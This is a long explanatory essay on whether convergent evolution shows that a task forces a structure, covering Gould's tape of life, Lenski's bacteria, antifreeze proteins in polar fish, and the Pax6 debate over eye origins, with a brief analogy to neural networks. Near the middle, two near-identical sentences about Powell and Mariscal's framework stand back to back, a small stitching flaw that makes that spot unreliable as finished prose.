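# Convergent evolution as evidence that a task forces a structure

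## What repeated evolution is supposed to show

Convergent evolution, or convergence, is similarity between lineages that they did not inherit from their common ancestor. Squid and vertebrates both have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image on a retina, though their common ancestor had nothing so complex. Bats and toothed whales both find prey by listening for echoes of their own calls. Insects and mammals both have brain circuits whose activity follows the direction the animal is facing. Many biologists read such cases as evidence that the task forces the structure. The strong form of this claim, structural necessity, is that any system doing a given task within given limits must have a particular structure.

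The counterpart of convergence is homology, similarity that lineages inherit from a common ancestor. A porpoise's fins are convergent with those of a fish, because porpoises descend from mammals that walked on land. A porpoise's flipper and a human arm are homologous, because both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor. The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings, because their last common ancestor had forelimbs but could not fly. Whether two structures count as convergent therefore depends on the level of description, meaning the amount and kind of detail used to compare them.

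Parallel evolution usually means that the lineages started out alike and then changed in the same way. Stickleback fish in separate glacial lakes, for example, have repeatedly lost the armour around their pelvis, each time through changes that switch off the same gene, *Pitx1*. The line between parallel and convergent evolution is hard to draw in practice, and *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint* (Losos, 2011) and *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) both count all independently evolved similarity as convergence. Lineages that converge in this sense may have started with many of the same genes or cell types, even when they are distant relatives. Biologists speak of deep homology when such shared inheritance helps to build structures that arose separately. The usual example is the gene *Pax6*, which is active in the development of both insect and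 vertebrate eyes.

### The tape of life

Arguments about what convergence shows tend to invoke a thought experiment that the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed in *Wonderful Life* (1989), his book about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of animal fossils about half a billion years old. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the seas where those animals lived, erasing everything that came after, and letting the tape run again. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes his concession that if each replay resembled the original, then what really happened "pretty much had to occur". But he expected that "any replay of the tape would lead evolution down a pathway radically different".

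Gould's reasons mostly concerned extinction. The early seas held many animal designs, only a few of which left descendants, and Gould thought that no observer at the time could have picked out the survivors by their anatomy. If ten designs in a hundred survive and luck alone settles which, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors. Later animals can only modify the body plans they inherit, so the early survivors shape everything that follows. Gould later directly denied structural necessity, describing the forms we know as fortuitous survivors from "a much larger set that could have functioned just as well", a line that *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* repeats.

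Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist whose work on Cambrian animals had inspired Gould, replied that the tape has in effect been replayed whenever separate lineages arrive at the same form from different beginnings. "The evolutionary routes are many," he wrote in 2003, "but the destinations are limited." Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, calls the process "remarkably predictable", and some of his strongest examples are molecular. In most animals, the proteins that detect light and smell belong to one large family, whose members cross the cell membrane seven times. The smell receptors of insects also cross it seven times but have a completely separate origin. Conway Morris even holds that something very like a human being was inevitable.

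In *Convergent Evolution*, McGhee likewise argues that few pathways are open to life, because the constraints of physics and geometry leave only "limited numbers of ways to solve a functional problem" (quoted by Blount and colleagues). If he is right, convergence provides the replays of evolution that Gould thought nobody could perform, and they mostly turn out the same.

Microbiologists have also replayed evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, and by 2018 they had passed 65,000 generations in flasks with little glucose. Much of their evolution was repeatable. All twelve populations became fitter and faster-growing, with larger cells, and mutations often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same DNA letter. But only one population began to feed on citrate, after about 31,000 generations.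 Citrate had been in every flask from the start, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it in the presence of oxygen. To test whether this change came from a rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, Blount and his co-workers restarted the population from frozen samples taken at 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in replays that began from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation had to be in place first.

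Conway Morris accepts the result but calls it "of only parochial relevance". He argues that the vast majority of other microbes can use citrate, and that wild *E. coli* sometimes can too, thanks to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. The first point is a good one, since it suggests that the ability can evolve from many starting points. The second is weaker, because a bacterium that picks up a plasmid acquires machinery that another bacterium had already evolved, rather than evolving it independently.

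The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gould granted that physical laws "set the channels in which organic design must evolve", but insisted that the channels are very broad compared with the details that interest biologists. He would have agreed that fast swimmers anywhere will be streamlined. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, fairly object that he gave no argument for the view that only the details are interesting. Still, his concession shifts the dispute to how much detail repeats, and from what range of starting points. Recent work has taken up the dispute in this form. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence* (2026) treats it as settled that evolution sometimes repeats itself and examines whether biologists can predict when. The review by Blount and colleagues already shows that close relatives evolve in similar ways more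 often than distant ones do, which is hard to explain if the task alone causes the repetition.

### From repetition to necessity

In a 1998 review of one of Conway Morris's books, Foote, in *Contingency and Convergence*, asked which features of life's history are inevitable and which contingent, "and how can we know the difference?" The reasoning that leads from convergence to necessity usually stays implicit. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

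1. Several lineages have structure S, and all of them face task T.
2. Their common ancestor lacked S, so S arose separately in each.
3. The lineages did not share inherited machinery that made S the easy thing to build.
4. Resemblance this close, this many times over, would be very unlikely by chance.
5. So natural selection favoured S in each lineage because S does T well.
6. Selection would not have led to S so regularly if other structures did T equally well.
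7. So T forces S: any system that does T within the same limits must have S.

Each premise can fail, and when one does, another explanation accounts for the repetition. The most common is that the lineages share inherited machinery. Crustaceans, an example Gould cited, have many times turned their front walking legs into feeding appendages. The lineages did so by redeploying the same inherited developmental pathways, so the repetition may be better evidence of how crustaceans grow than of what feeding requires.

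Developmental bias is closely related to this. Some variants arise more readily than others, whatever their use. Losos gives the example of salamanders, in which the number of toes depends partly on the number of cells in the limb bud. A smaller body or larger cells will leave fewer cells in the bud, and many species have gone from five toes to four in this way. The explanation doesn't require four toes to be better than five. Selection on another trait can have the same effect. If a habitat favours small salamanders, and they become small by keeping juvenile features, they may end up with webbed feet as well.

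Chance produces more similarity between species than one might expect. A DNA position has only four possible letters, so unrelated species will often undergo the same change. Body shapes can also drift towards each other without selection. To judge whether a resemblance is surprising, one needs a null model, a calculation of how much similarity would arise without the cause under test.

Then there is selective listing. A case enters a catalogue of convergence because it converged, and the error that results is ascertainment bias. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but Blount and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never grew them. They add that one could as easily compile a catalogue of one-offs, with elephants, chameleons, the platypus and the two-leaved desert plant *Welwitschia* in it. (Geerat Vermeij's 2006 survey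 of innovations is one attempt to look at unique and repeated cases together.)

Even the premise that the lineages face the same task needs checking. Hawks and shrikes use a hooked beak to seize prey, but the Australian shrike-tit uses a similar beak to rip bark off trees.

Suppose that none of these rivals applies. The evidence may still support any of three conclusions, which writers on convergence often run together:

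- S is reachable: evolution can get to it from various starting points.
- S is likely: most lineages that face T will evolve it.
- Nothing else would work: no other structure does T within the same limits.

Repeated evolution of S is good evidence that lineages can evolve it, but much weaker evidence that they are likely to. Suppose 500 lineages face T and each has a 1% chance of evolving S. About five should evolve it, and the probability that at least two do is 96%. A catalogue of convergent evolution would then include S but omit the roughly 495 lineages that did not evolve it.

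Of these conclusions, repetition alone gives the least support to structural necessity, the claim that nothing other than S would work. S could appear in every lineage that faces T even if good substitutes exist, because the substitutes might be harder to reach from where those lineages began. Woodpeckers, for example, get grubs out of dead wood with a hammering beak and a long bristly tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses chiselling teeth and a long, flexible finger. Birds have no fingers and primates have no beaks, so neither was likely to evolve the other's method. If every grub-hunter in the world had been a bird, a biologist might well have concluded that the job requires a beak.

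### When repetition is a valid experiment

The philosophers of biology Powell and Mariscal have given the most careful account of what convergence can prove. They treat it as a natural experiment, meaning a comparison of cases in nature that differ in the relevant cause and are alike or controlled in other respects. Natural experiments can go wrong just as laboratory experiments can, and what has to be controlled depends on the question. Gould argued that evolutionary outcomes depend on inherited ways of developing that could easily have been different. If all the lineages in a comparison share the same way of developing, the comparison cannot test his thesis, because it holds fixed what he thought would vary.

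Their main example is *Anolis*, a genus of Caribbean lizards. On one island after another, these lizards have evolved the same set of habitat specialists, including long-legged sprinters in open places and short-legged climbers on twigs. Losos and his colleagues took this as evidence against Gould, as did the philosopher John Beatty. Powell and Mariscal disagree. The lizards are separated by sea, but they all started as *Anolis*, with much the same development, and that shared start could explain the repetition. The sticklebacks are a clearer case because the shared gene is known. Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetition", in which selection acts repeatedly on inherited machinery that is itself an accident of history. Gould's view predicts this kind of repetition, so it isn't evidence against him, however often it occurs. Powell and Mariscal call all other repetition true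 convergence.

To tell how much a given case is worth, they ask about three things.

Specificity is how detailed the repeated trait is. Blubber, for example, is more specific than insulation. McGhee has predicted that any large, fast swimmers in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa will have streamlined bodies and look very much like a porpoise or a shark. If he means only that they will be streamlined, Gould would agree with him. The evidence doesn't support a closer resemblance, because the fuller dolphin-like shape has evolved only among vertebrates. Squid are also streamlined, but they share little else with sharks except camera eyes.

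Cases of convergent evolution are more independent the less inherited machinery they share. Distance on the family tree is a rough measure of this, so a few origins in very distant groups are stronger evidence than dozens within one family. But distance is unreliable because of deep homology, in which distantly related groups build similar features using genes inherited from a common ancestor. The better method is to disable genes in the laboratory and see which ones produce the feature.

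Scope is how common the conditions for the trait are, so the rarest condition limits it. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but only where there were beetles. Vessels for carrying water have evolved far less often, but they depend only on the physics of water, which is the same everywhere.

| Repeated trait | Specificity | Independence | Scope | Weight against Gould |
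|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streamlined body | low | high | wide | little, since he would accept it |
| Dolphin-like body | high | low, vertebrates only | narrow | little |
| Red, trumpet-shaped hummingbird flowers | high | low | narrow | little |
| Image-forming eyes | high | high, with some shared genes and cells | wide | among the strongest cases, not decisive |

Conway Morris counts more than 70 origins of ant mimicry among insects and spiders, but all of them depended on the existence of ants, which may not have been inevitable. Powell and Mariscal object that existing catalogues group such cases with eyes and streamlining, as if each were equally good evidence against contingency, and so obscure their best evidence. They call this the lumping problem.

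I find little to quarrel with there, but their framework has a narrower target than structural necessity.

The complaint is a fair one, but the framework has a narrower target than structural necessity.

Powell and Mariscal ask whether reasonably specific outcomes would appear at all in most histories of life. They point out that a few true convergences among many failures are enough for that purpose. But anyone who claims that task T forces structure S has to explain the failures. A trait could also score high on specificity, independence and scope and still have substitutes that work just as well. Powell and Mariscal admit that any apparent true convergence may be a Gouldian repetition produced by some hidden shared cause, a doubt that only life from another planet could remove.

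### Neural networks and the order of the tests

People make the same inference about artificial neural networks. These are programs made of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a simple function of the total. Training usually works by gradient descent. The weights start at random values, and the training program measures the network's error E on a set of examples. It then works out how E would change if each weight w changed slightly, and replaces w with w − η(∂E/∂w), where η is a small step size. Repeating this many times reduces the error. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle should do, but they come to respond to each input with a characteristic pattern of activity, which is the network's representation of that input. Similar representations in separately trained networks (representational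 convergence) could be evidence that the task forced the result, as with eyes, because the networks have no common ancestor and began with different random weights. Networks also have the advantage that researchers can repeat the process at will. But the networks often share the same data, wiring plans and training method, and these may cause the similarity, as inherited machinery may in animals.

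The rival explanations suggest an order for studying both animals and networks. The first step is to fix the level of description, since bats and birds evolved wings separately but inherited the forelimbs from a common ancestor. The next steps are to test whether the cases are independent and then to compare their similarity with a null model. Counting failures is worthwhile only after that, because until then nobody knows which cases are successes. These steps can establish that S arose separately, and how often. Going further requires deriving S from physical limits, preferably before looking at the cases, and then searching for other structures that do the same job, because a derivation can easily leave out an alternative that its author never thought of.

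## Choosing the level at which two structures count as the same

Insects have evolved ears more than 20 times, on their wings, legs and bodies. Each ear has a thin membrane that vibrates when sound reaches it, as a vertebrate eardrum does. Insect and vertebrate ears match in this part of their anatomy, but the developmental machinery that builds them is radically different. If an ear is any organ that turns vibrations into nerve signals that guide behaviour, then detectors without a drum match too. Powell and Mariscal, who discuss the case, point out that organs fitting the broadest description are the most likely to evolve repeatedly, but that this description also specifies the least about their structure.

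A biologist describing a trait chooses both a level of organisation, such as genes, cells or organs, and a degree of abstraction. Blubber and insulation differ only in abstraction, since both are features of an animal's covering. "Strategies for keeping a viable internal temperature" is more abstract than either, and every living animal has some. The two choices are easy to confuse because people use "level" for both. A biologist can describe a gene vaguely ("it codes for a protein that leaves the cell") and an organ in detail, so comparing genes instead of organs doesn't by itself make a comparison stricter.

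A vague enough description makes convergence certain. Suppose a task has several solutions, and each lineage independently arrives at solution i with probability pᵢ. The probability that two lineages match is then Σpᵢ². Counting solutions 1 and 2 as the same replaces p₁² + p₂² in that sum with (p₁ + p₂)², which is larger by 2p₁p₂. With 20 equally likely solutions, two lineages match 5% of the time. Sorting those solutions into two groups of ten raises the match rate to 50%, and putting them all in one group raises it to 100%, even though the organisms haven't changed.

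For nervous systems, the usual scheme comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information:

- The problem: what the system works out, and why that is useful.
- The procedure: how it represents the information, and the steps from input to output.
- The physical mechanism: the parts that carry out those steps.

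After wandering in search of food, an animal has to get back to its nest. The problem of working out the direction and distance home from its own movements is called path integration. One procedure keeps a running total and updates it with every step. Another stores each leg of the journey and adds them up at the end. The mechanism for a running total might be a group of cells that keep one another active, or a change in the strength of their connections.

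In a study of convergence, a match at the level of the problem provides very little evidence, because researchers usually choose animals that face the same problem. Matches in procedure and mechanism need their own evidence. Two brains that both track heading may not both use a ring attractor, a circuit whose stable activity states form a closed loop.

### Antifreeze proteins, from gene to organ

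Polar fish are a good worked example because biologists have studied their antifreeze proteins at every level from the DNA to the organ. The body fluids of a typical marine fish freeze at −0.7 to −1.0 °C, but seawater stays liquid down to −1.9 °C. A fish in water between those temperatures will freeze if ice enters its body. Antifreeze proteins prevent this by sticking to the ice crystals and stopping their growth. Zhuang and Cheng (2021), in *Propagation of a De Novo Gene under Natural Selection*, measured this effect by cooling droplets of blood serum that each held one tiny crystal. Serum from four northern cod species kept the crystal small until the temperature was 0.86 to 1.1 °C below its melting point.

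Notothenioids (the main group of fish in the Southern Ocean) and several northern cods rely on antifreeze glycoproteins, which are proteins that carry sugars. These fish belong to different orders, but Zhuang and Cheng call their proteins nearly indistinguishable. Both are chains that repeat three amino acids (threonine, then alanine or proline, then alanine), with the same double sugar on each threonine. The chains have from four to 55 or more repeats.

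The genes are also partly alike. Chen, DeVries and Cheng (1997), in *Convergent evolution of antifreeze glycoproteins in Antarctic notothenioid fish and Arctic cod*, found that in both groups each gene codes for many antifreeze molecules in a row, separated by short spacers that the fish later cuts. But the sequences suggest separate origins. The Antarctic gene comes from a gene for trypsinogen, the precursor of a digestive enzyme, while the cod gene shares no sequence with the trypsinogen gene. The spacers and the positions of the non-coding DNA that interrupts the genes also differ between the two groups. Most amino acids have several three-letter DNA codes, and the two groups use different ones to encode the same amino acid repeat.

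In *Molecular mechanism and history of non-sense to sense evolution of antifreeze glycoprotein* (2019), Zhuang, Yang and colleagues worked out the history of the cod gene by comparing three species that have it with four that make no antifreeze. The gene arose from DNA that coded for no protein. A change of one letter probably turned a nine-letter piece of this DNA into code for threonine-alanine-alanine, and repeated copying of the piece produced the long chain. The DNA just upstream happened to contain a usable signal for exporting a protein from the cell. A one-letter shift joined the signal to the repeats, and then a chromosomal rearrangement seems to have brought in a promoter, the switch that turns a gene on.

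The Antarctic repeat also grew from a nine-letter piece, but that piece lay across a boundary between coding and non-coding DNA in the trypsinogen gene, which supplied the export signal as well. The two genes therefore have different sources, but both arose by repeated copying of a short sequence, so even their origins converge when described abstractly enough.

The two groups also match at the level of the organ. For three decades researchers mostly thought fish antifreeze came from the liver, until *Nonhepatic origin of notothenioid antifreeze reveals pancreatic synthesis as common mechanism* (2006) reported that the Antarctic fish make none there. Evans, Hellman and colleagues, in *Synthesis and recycling of antifreeze glycoproteins in polar fishes*, found that both groups make it in the pancreas and release it into the gut. Both groups inherited a pancreas, and the Antarctic gene evolved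 from a pancreatic gene, so its activity there may also be inherited. The cod gene did not come from a pancreatic gene, which makes its activity in the same organ more interesting.

### How the count changes

Other fish use quite different proteins to stop ice from growing. Type I antifreeze is a helix rich in alanine. Type II is globular and evolved from lectins, which bind sugars. Type III is also globular but evolved from an enzyme, sialic acid synthase.

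The type I antifreeze proteins of different fish evolved independently, although they look related. *Helical Antifreeze Proteins Have Independently Evolved in Fishes on Four Occasions* (Graham, Hobbs and colleagues, 2013) compared the DNA of four groups of fish that make them and found striking differences, both in the non-coding parts and in the choice of codons. *Diverse Origins of Near-identical Antifreeze Proteins in Unrelated Fish Lineages* (Rives, Lamba and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this with whole genomes, tracing the proteins of three lineages to three different precursors. *Origin of an antifreeze protein gene in response to Cenozoic climate change* (Graham, Gauthier and Davies, 2022) showed that the precursor in flounders was an antiviral gene.

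The genes for type II antifreeze proteins are evidence against convergence. Powell and Mariscal give type II as an example of a very specific molecule that has evolved "a handful of times". But in *Lateral Transfer of a Lectin-Like Antifreeze Protein Gene in Fishes*, Graham, Lougheed and colleagues (2008) argued that the gene had passed between species, because separate evolution cannot explain the close match between the proteins of herring, smelt and sea raven. Herring and smelt diverged more than 200 million years ago, yet several of the gene's introns are over 90% identical. Selection for a better antifreeze would not produce this similarity, because introns are non-coding stretches that the cell removes before it makes the protein.

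On this evidence, antifreeze proteins have arisen in fish at least eight times: twice as glycoproteins, four times as type I, and once each as types II and III. How many of those origins count as the same structure depends on the level at which we describe the proteins.

| Description | Origins that fit, out of eight |
|---|---|
| A protein that stops ice growing | 8 |
| A long, repetitive protein | 6 |
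| An alanine-rich helix | 4 |
| A glycoprotein with the threonine-alanine-alanine repeat | 2 |
| A protein from a trypsinogen gene | 1 |

All of these rows are correct, but the first row's perfect score is little evidence for necessity, because the list contains only antifreeze proteins. Some fish protect themselves with small molecules such as glycerol, so cold water does not force a fish to use a protein. The second row is more interesting because bacteria, fungi, plants and insects have antifreeze proteins too, and *Smelt was the likely beneficiary of an antifreeze gene laterally transferred* notes that most of them are repetitive, with a flat surface that binds to ice. This suggests that repetition is an easy way to build such a surface, but it can't be the only way, since the globular types II and III also work.

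### Fast swimmers on Europa

McGhee's prediction about Europa first describes "streamlined, fusiform bodies" (fusiform means spindle-shaped), then, in the same sentence, a close likeness to a porpoise, an ichthyosaur, a swordfish or a shark. If a probe found a fast, spindle-shaped animal that propelled itself with a jet of water, as squid do, the animal would fit the first description but not the second. Anyone could defend the prediction by citing only the first description, but that one was unlikely to be wrong, because most other shapes create more drag at speed.

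Even the four model animals differ, and "very similar" doesn't specify which differences matter. Sharks beat their tails from side to side, while porpoises beat theirs up and down because they descend from running mammals whose spines flexed that way. To make the prediction usable, one would have to specify whether it covers the tail, the direction of its beat or the position of the fins.

A more specific prediction need not involve resemblance to a particular animal. Northwestern University's *Diverse sea creatures evolved to reach same swimming solution* (2015) describes a study of 22 animals of many shapes that swim by rippling long fins. This way of swimming evolved at least eight times in three phyla, the major divisions of the animal kingdom. The researchers found that all the animals had much the same ratio of ripple length to sideways fin movement, and that this ratio gives the most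 speed. Predicting that ratio for Europa would be far more exact than predicting "streamlined", and would not require a vertebrate body, but the prediction would apply only to animals with fins of that kind.

### The dispute over "parallel" and "convergent"

Biologists have argued for decades about whether parallel and convergent evolution are different, and much of the argument is about which level of description should decide. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, trace the terms to anatomists of the late 1800s, who called similarity parallel in close relatives and convergent in distant ones. But nobody can say how closely related two lineages must be to count as close. Cerca, in *A simple conceptual framework and nomenclature for studying repeated, parallel and convergent*, mentions sticklebacks and manatees, which both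 have a reduced pelvis with a common genetic basis. A fish and a mammal seem distantly related, but less so when compared with microbes whose lineages separated more than 950 million years ago.

Gould wanted to use mechanism instead, calling evolution parallel when the lineages inherited the machinery that generates the trait and convergent when they did not. This is appealing because shared machinery weakens the case for necessity. But "the same mechanism" could mean the same mutation, gene or pathway. Scossa and colleagues note that the same amino-acid change affects pigmentation in beach mice and mammoths, while populations of a single species sometimes reach the same trait through different genes.

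Cerca also raises a logical problem. Suppose lineage A builds a trait with genes 1 and 2, lineage B with genes 1 and 3, and lineage C with genes 3 and 4. A and B share a gene, so they evolved in parallel, and so did B and C. But A and C share none of these genes, so they converged, although all three lineages have the same trait.

One way to defend Gould's criterion is to count only the machinery specifically responsible for the trait. Powell and Mariscal favour something like this. It answers the objection that any two animals share some relevant genes, but it doesn't resolve Cerca's example, since all four of those genes could be specifically responsible.

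Cerca would keep both terms, calling evolution parallel if the lineages' ancestors were alike in the trait and convergent if they were not. Scossa and colleagues object that such definitions ignore mechanism. They would rather call all these cases convergent evolution and treat them as a spectrum.

Whether the antifreeze glycoproteins count as convergent or parallel depends on the definition, even though the facts about the fish are undisputed. The fish are distantly related and their antifreeze genes have separate origins, so the proteins converged by the first two definitions. By Cerca's definition they arguably evolved in parallel, since both groups of fish started without antifreeze. Mechanism does separate cases, but only by degrees, and only once someone has specified which part of the mechanism matters. For judging whether a task forces a structure, it seems better to use one term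 for all cases and to record, for each case, where the lineages started and what machinery they shared.

### Rules for choosing a description

The structure should be described before its independent origins are counted, because a biologist who looks at the fish first can always pick whichever row of the table suits the argument. The description should give both the level of organisation and the degree of abstraction, and the test of independence has to use the same description. For example, evidence that the antifreeze glycoprotein genes arose separately does not show that the pancreas did.

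Writing down what would count as a different solution also helps. If the claim is that icy water forces fish to make an antifreeze protein, glycerol is a different solution. If the claim is that the protein must be repetitive, type III antifreeze protein is a different solution, because it isn't repetitive. If no imaginable animal would count as having a different solution, as when the claim is that animals need "strategies for keeping a viable internal temperature", the claim cannot fail, so the cases are no evidence for it.

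When several descriptions pass these tests, the best one predicts features that nobody used to pick the cases. Biologists first grouped the Antarctic fish with the northern cods because of their proteins, and only later learned that both make these proteins in the pancreas. That is some reason to think the grouping reflects more than a resemblance between two molecules. A failed prediction can also show where the likeness ends. The proteins are so nearly identical that one might have expected the genes behind them to be related, but they are not.

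## Checking independence: did eyes evolve separately?

Camera eyes pose the opposite problem to antifreeze glycoproteins. Squid and fish eyes develop so differently that anatomists long assumed they evolved separately, but since the 1990s geneticists have found that some of the same genes help build both. Squid and fish inherited those genes from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. Because of this shared inheritance, called deep homology, the best-known example of convergence might not be two independent cases.

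### The two camera eyes compared

Fish and octopuses both have eyes with a pupil, a spherical lens and a retina at the back, but their embryos make the retina from different tissue. A fish's retina grows out of the brain as a pocket. An octopus's retina, like those of squid and other cephalopods, forms from the embryo's outer layer, which folds inwards. Land (2000) points out in *The Evolution of Eyes* that the two retinas also face opposite ways. In the octopus, the light-sensitive ends of the receptor cells point towards the lens, and the nerve fibres leave from behind. In the fish, the receptors point away from the light. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and then pass through it, which is why vertebrates have a blind spot.

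The receptor cells differ too. They all catch light with opsins, proteins in the cell membrane, and need a large area of membrane to hold enough opsins. Fish receptors get this area from a stack of discs on a cilium, a hair-like projection, so biologists call them ciliary. Octopus receptors have microvilli instead, which are tiny finger-like projections, and biologists call them rhabdomeric.

Even the electrical response to light is opposite in the two types of photoreceptor, as Vöcking, Macias-Muñoz and colleagues (2022) describe in *Deep Diversity*. In a vertebrate rod, light sets off reactions that break down cyclic GMP, a small molecule that had been holding ion channels open. The channels close and the voltage inside the cell falls. In the rhabdomeric receptors of a fruit fly, the best-studied example, light acts through a different set of proteins to open channels, and the voltage rises.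 Fish and octopuses also begin processing the image in different places, the fish in the retina and the octopus outside the eye, in the optic lobe of the brain.

Vertebrate and squid lenses are both densest at the centre, which sharpens the image, but they form differently. In vertebrates, a pocket of skin pinches off and its cells fill with clear proteins called crystallins. In squid, a ring of cells around the future lens sends out long extensions that fuse into plates, according to *Co-option of the limb patterning program in cephalopod eye development* (Neal, McCulloch and colleagues, 2022). The main proteins in the plates, S-crystallins, belong to a family that expanded only among octopuses, squid and their close relatives. Zhang, Mao and colleagues found no S-crystallin genes in nautilus, which has a pinhole eye without a lens (*The genome of Nautilus pompilius illuminates eye evolution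 and biomineralization*, 2021).

### How anatomists counted forty origins

In 1977 Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr used differences of this kind to estimate how many times light-sensitive organs had evolved across the animal kingdom. They looked at whether an eye was compound or single-chambered, whether it came from skin or nerve tissue, which way the receptors faced, and whether the receptors had cilia or microvilli. They concluded that these organs had evolved separately in at least 40 lines, and possibly as many as 65.

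The count depends on these features hardly ever changing once a lineage has them. Otherwise, a single ancestral eye could have given rise to every combination. Land thinks such changes are very rare, and adds that he would not expect the descendants of one working prototype to vary so much. He allows that horseshoe crabs and spiders may be an exception, since they belong to the same larger group, but horseshoe crabs have compound eyes and spiders have single-chambered ones.

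The number is also easy to misuse, because it refers to lines of photoreceptors and not to camera eyes. Most of the 40 lines produced only pigmented pits less than a tenth of a millimetre across, which detect roughly where light is coming from. Land estimated that only about a quarter led to eyes that can resolve an image. Citing all 40 origins as evidence that seeing requires a lens therefore includes about 30 whose eyes do not form an image.

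Later work has not lowered the estimate. Salvini-Plawen still defended many origins three decades later, in *Photoreception and the Polyphyletic Evolution of Photoreceptors (with Special Reference to Mollusca)* (2008). Vöcking and colleagues give a minimum of 40 to 60, which recent molecular studies may raise. Jellyfish and their relatives probably account for at least nine origins.

### Eyes on legs and wings

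The challenge to the idea that eyes evolved separately came from a fruit-fly gene, *eyeless*. Flies with a damaged copy have small eyes or none. In 1994 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel discovered that *eyeless* is the fly's version of *Pax6*, a gene already known from mice with small eyes and from people born with little or no iris. *Pax6* codes for a transcription factor, a protein that binds to DNA and turns other genes on or off. In one of the two regions that bind to DNA, the fly and mouse proteins are 94% identical.

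If an animal loses its eyes when a gene fails, the gene is necessary for eyes, but many other genes may be too. Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995), in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, therefore tried turning on *eyeless* in tissues that don't normally form eyes. They crossed two stocks of flies. One carried a yeast gene, GAL4, that was active in parts of the developing legs, wings and antennae. The other carried an extra copy of *eyeless* behind a stretch of DNA that the GAL4 protein binds to. The offspring inherited both, so they made the eyeless protein wherever they made GAL4.

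All of these offspring grew extra eye tissue when raised at 25 °C, on their wings, all six legs and their antennae. One eye on a wing had about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal eye, and sections through an antennal eye showed the full range of cell types. Halder and colleagues estimated that more than 2,500 genes take part in building a fly's eye. They proposed that *eyeless* controls all of these genes, directly or indirectly, and called it the master control gene.

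They then put the mouse gene into flies. It too produced eyes on the flies' legs, and these were fly eyes, with facets. *Squid Pax-6 and eye development* (Tomarev, Callaerts and Kos, 1997) reported that the squid gene also works in flies. Gehring and his co-workers later did the reverse, injecting the fly versions of the gene into frog embryos, some of which developed a second retina or lens.

Gehring made the full case for a single origin in a 2005 lecture paper, *New Perspectives on Eye Development and the Evolution of Eyes and Photoreceptors*. A transcription factor can control any gene that has the right binding site next to it, so nothing about making eyes requires *Pax6* in particular. If flatworms, flies and people all use it, he argued, they must have inherited the arrangement. The ancestral eye need only have had two cells, a photoreceptor and a pigment cell to shade it, like those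 of the flatworm *Polycelis* today. Selection could not have favoured such an eye until both cells were in place, so Gehring considered its origin a rare accident, most unlikely to have happened 40 times. Lineages later elaborated the eye by inserting genes between *Pax6* at the top of the regulatory hierarchy and the opsins at the bottom. One of the fly's lens proteins, for example, comes from a family of proteins that form the insect's outer covering, and vertebrates have nothing like it. Gehring also pointed out that a single class of animals, the clams, scallops and their relatives, includes species with camera, compound and mirror eyes. He also reported that Mayr himself had conceded in 2001 that the older view might be wrong.

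The argument from *Pax6* is serious, because it is hard to see why so many lineages would use the same gene if their eyes had evolved separately. The argument from improbability is weaker, and Gehring's own paper contains a counterexample. The larva of the box jellyfish *Tripedalia* has single cells that hold both light-sensitive microvilli and shading pigment, with a cilium for steering. Such a cell is useful on its own, so selection could have acted before any two-celled eye existed. The variety among clams and scallops might mean either that one eye changed its type or that several eyes evolved separately.

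Gehring proposed a single origin only for a two-celled organ, and he accepted that the later eye types arose partly by convergence. His theory doesn't require the common ancestor of squid and fish to have had a lens.

### Other jobs for the same genes

*Pax6* has many roles besides eye development. Mouse embryos with no working copy lack eyes, a nose and a large part of the forebrain. Tomarev and colleagues found the gene active in the eye, the organ of smell, the brain and the arms of squid embryos. The roundworm *C. elegans* has *Pax6* but no eyes, yet Gehring's group found that the worm's gene can produce eyes on a fly.

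Gehring's explanation was that the worm's ancestors lost their eyes and kept the gene for its other jobs. That is plausible, but it weakens the fly experiments as evidence for a single origin. If those other jobs are enough to keep the protein able to trigger eye growth in a fly, the success of the mouse and squid genes doesn't show what *Pax6* did in the common ancestor. The gene may have organised the front of the body and become involved in eyes later, perhaps many times, which is the view Land prefers.

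More recent experiments tentatively support the same conclusion. In *Ancestral role of Pax6 in chordate brain regionalization*, Kozmik and Kozmikova (2024) weakened *Pax6* in amphioxus, a small fish-like relative of vertebrates, by deleting two amino acids from the Pax6 protein. Gene activity changed in several parts of the larva's brain, but the photoreceptors appeared unaffected. The altered protein still worked a little, so amphioxus may need *Pax6* for its photoreceptors after all.

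Sea urchin larvae are a clearer case. They have ciliary photoreceptors that probably share an origin with ours. In *Ciliary photoreceptors in sea urchin larvae indicate pan-deuterostome cell type conservation*, Valencia, Feuda and colleagues (2021) detected no *Pax6* activity in these cells at any stage they examined. They also did not detect three other genes that usually accompany *Pax6* in developing eyes. All four genes were active together in a canal that filters the larva's body fluid, so the group is evidently not reserved for eyes.

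"Master control" also overstates what the gene can do in a fly. *Identification of Retinal Transformation Hot Spots in Developing Drosophila Epithelia* describes a search through 5,037 genetic combinations in which the experimenters turned on *eyeless* or related genes in different tissues. Only 89 combinations produced adult flies with extra compound eyes. Some of the others killed the fly before it could grow any, but the results still suggest the gene works only in tissue that is ready to respond.

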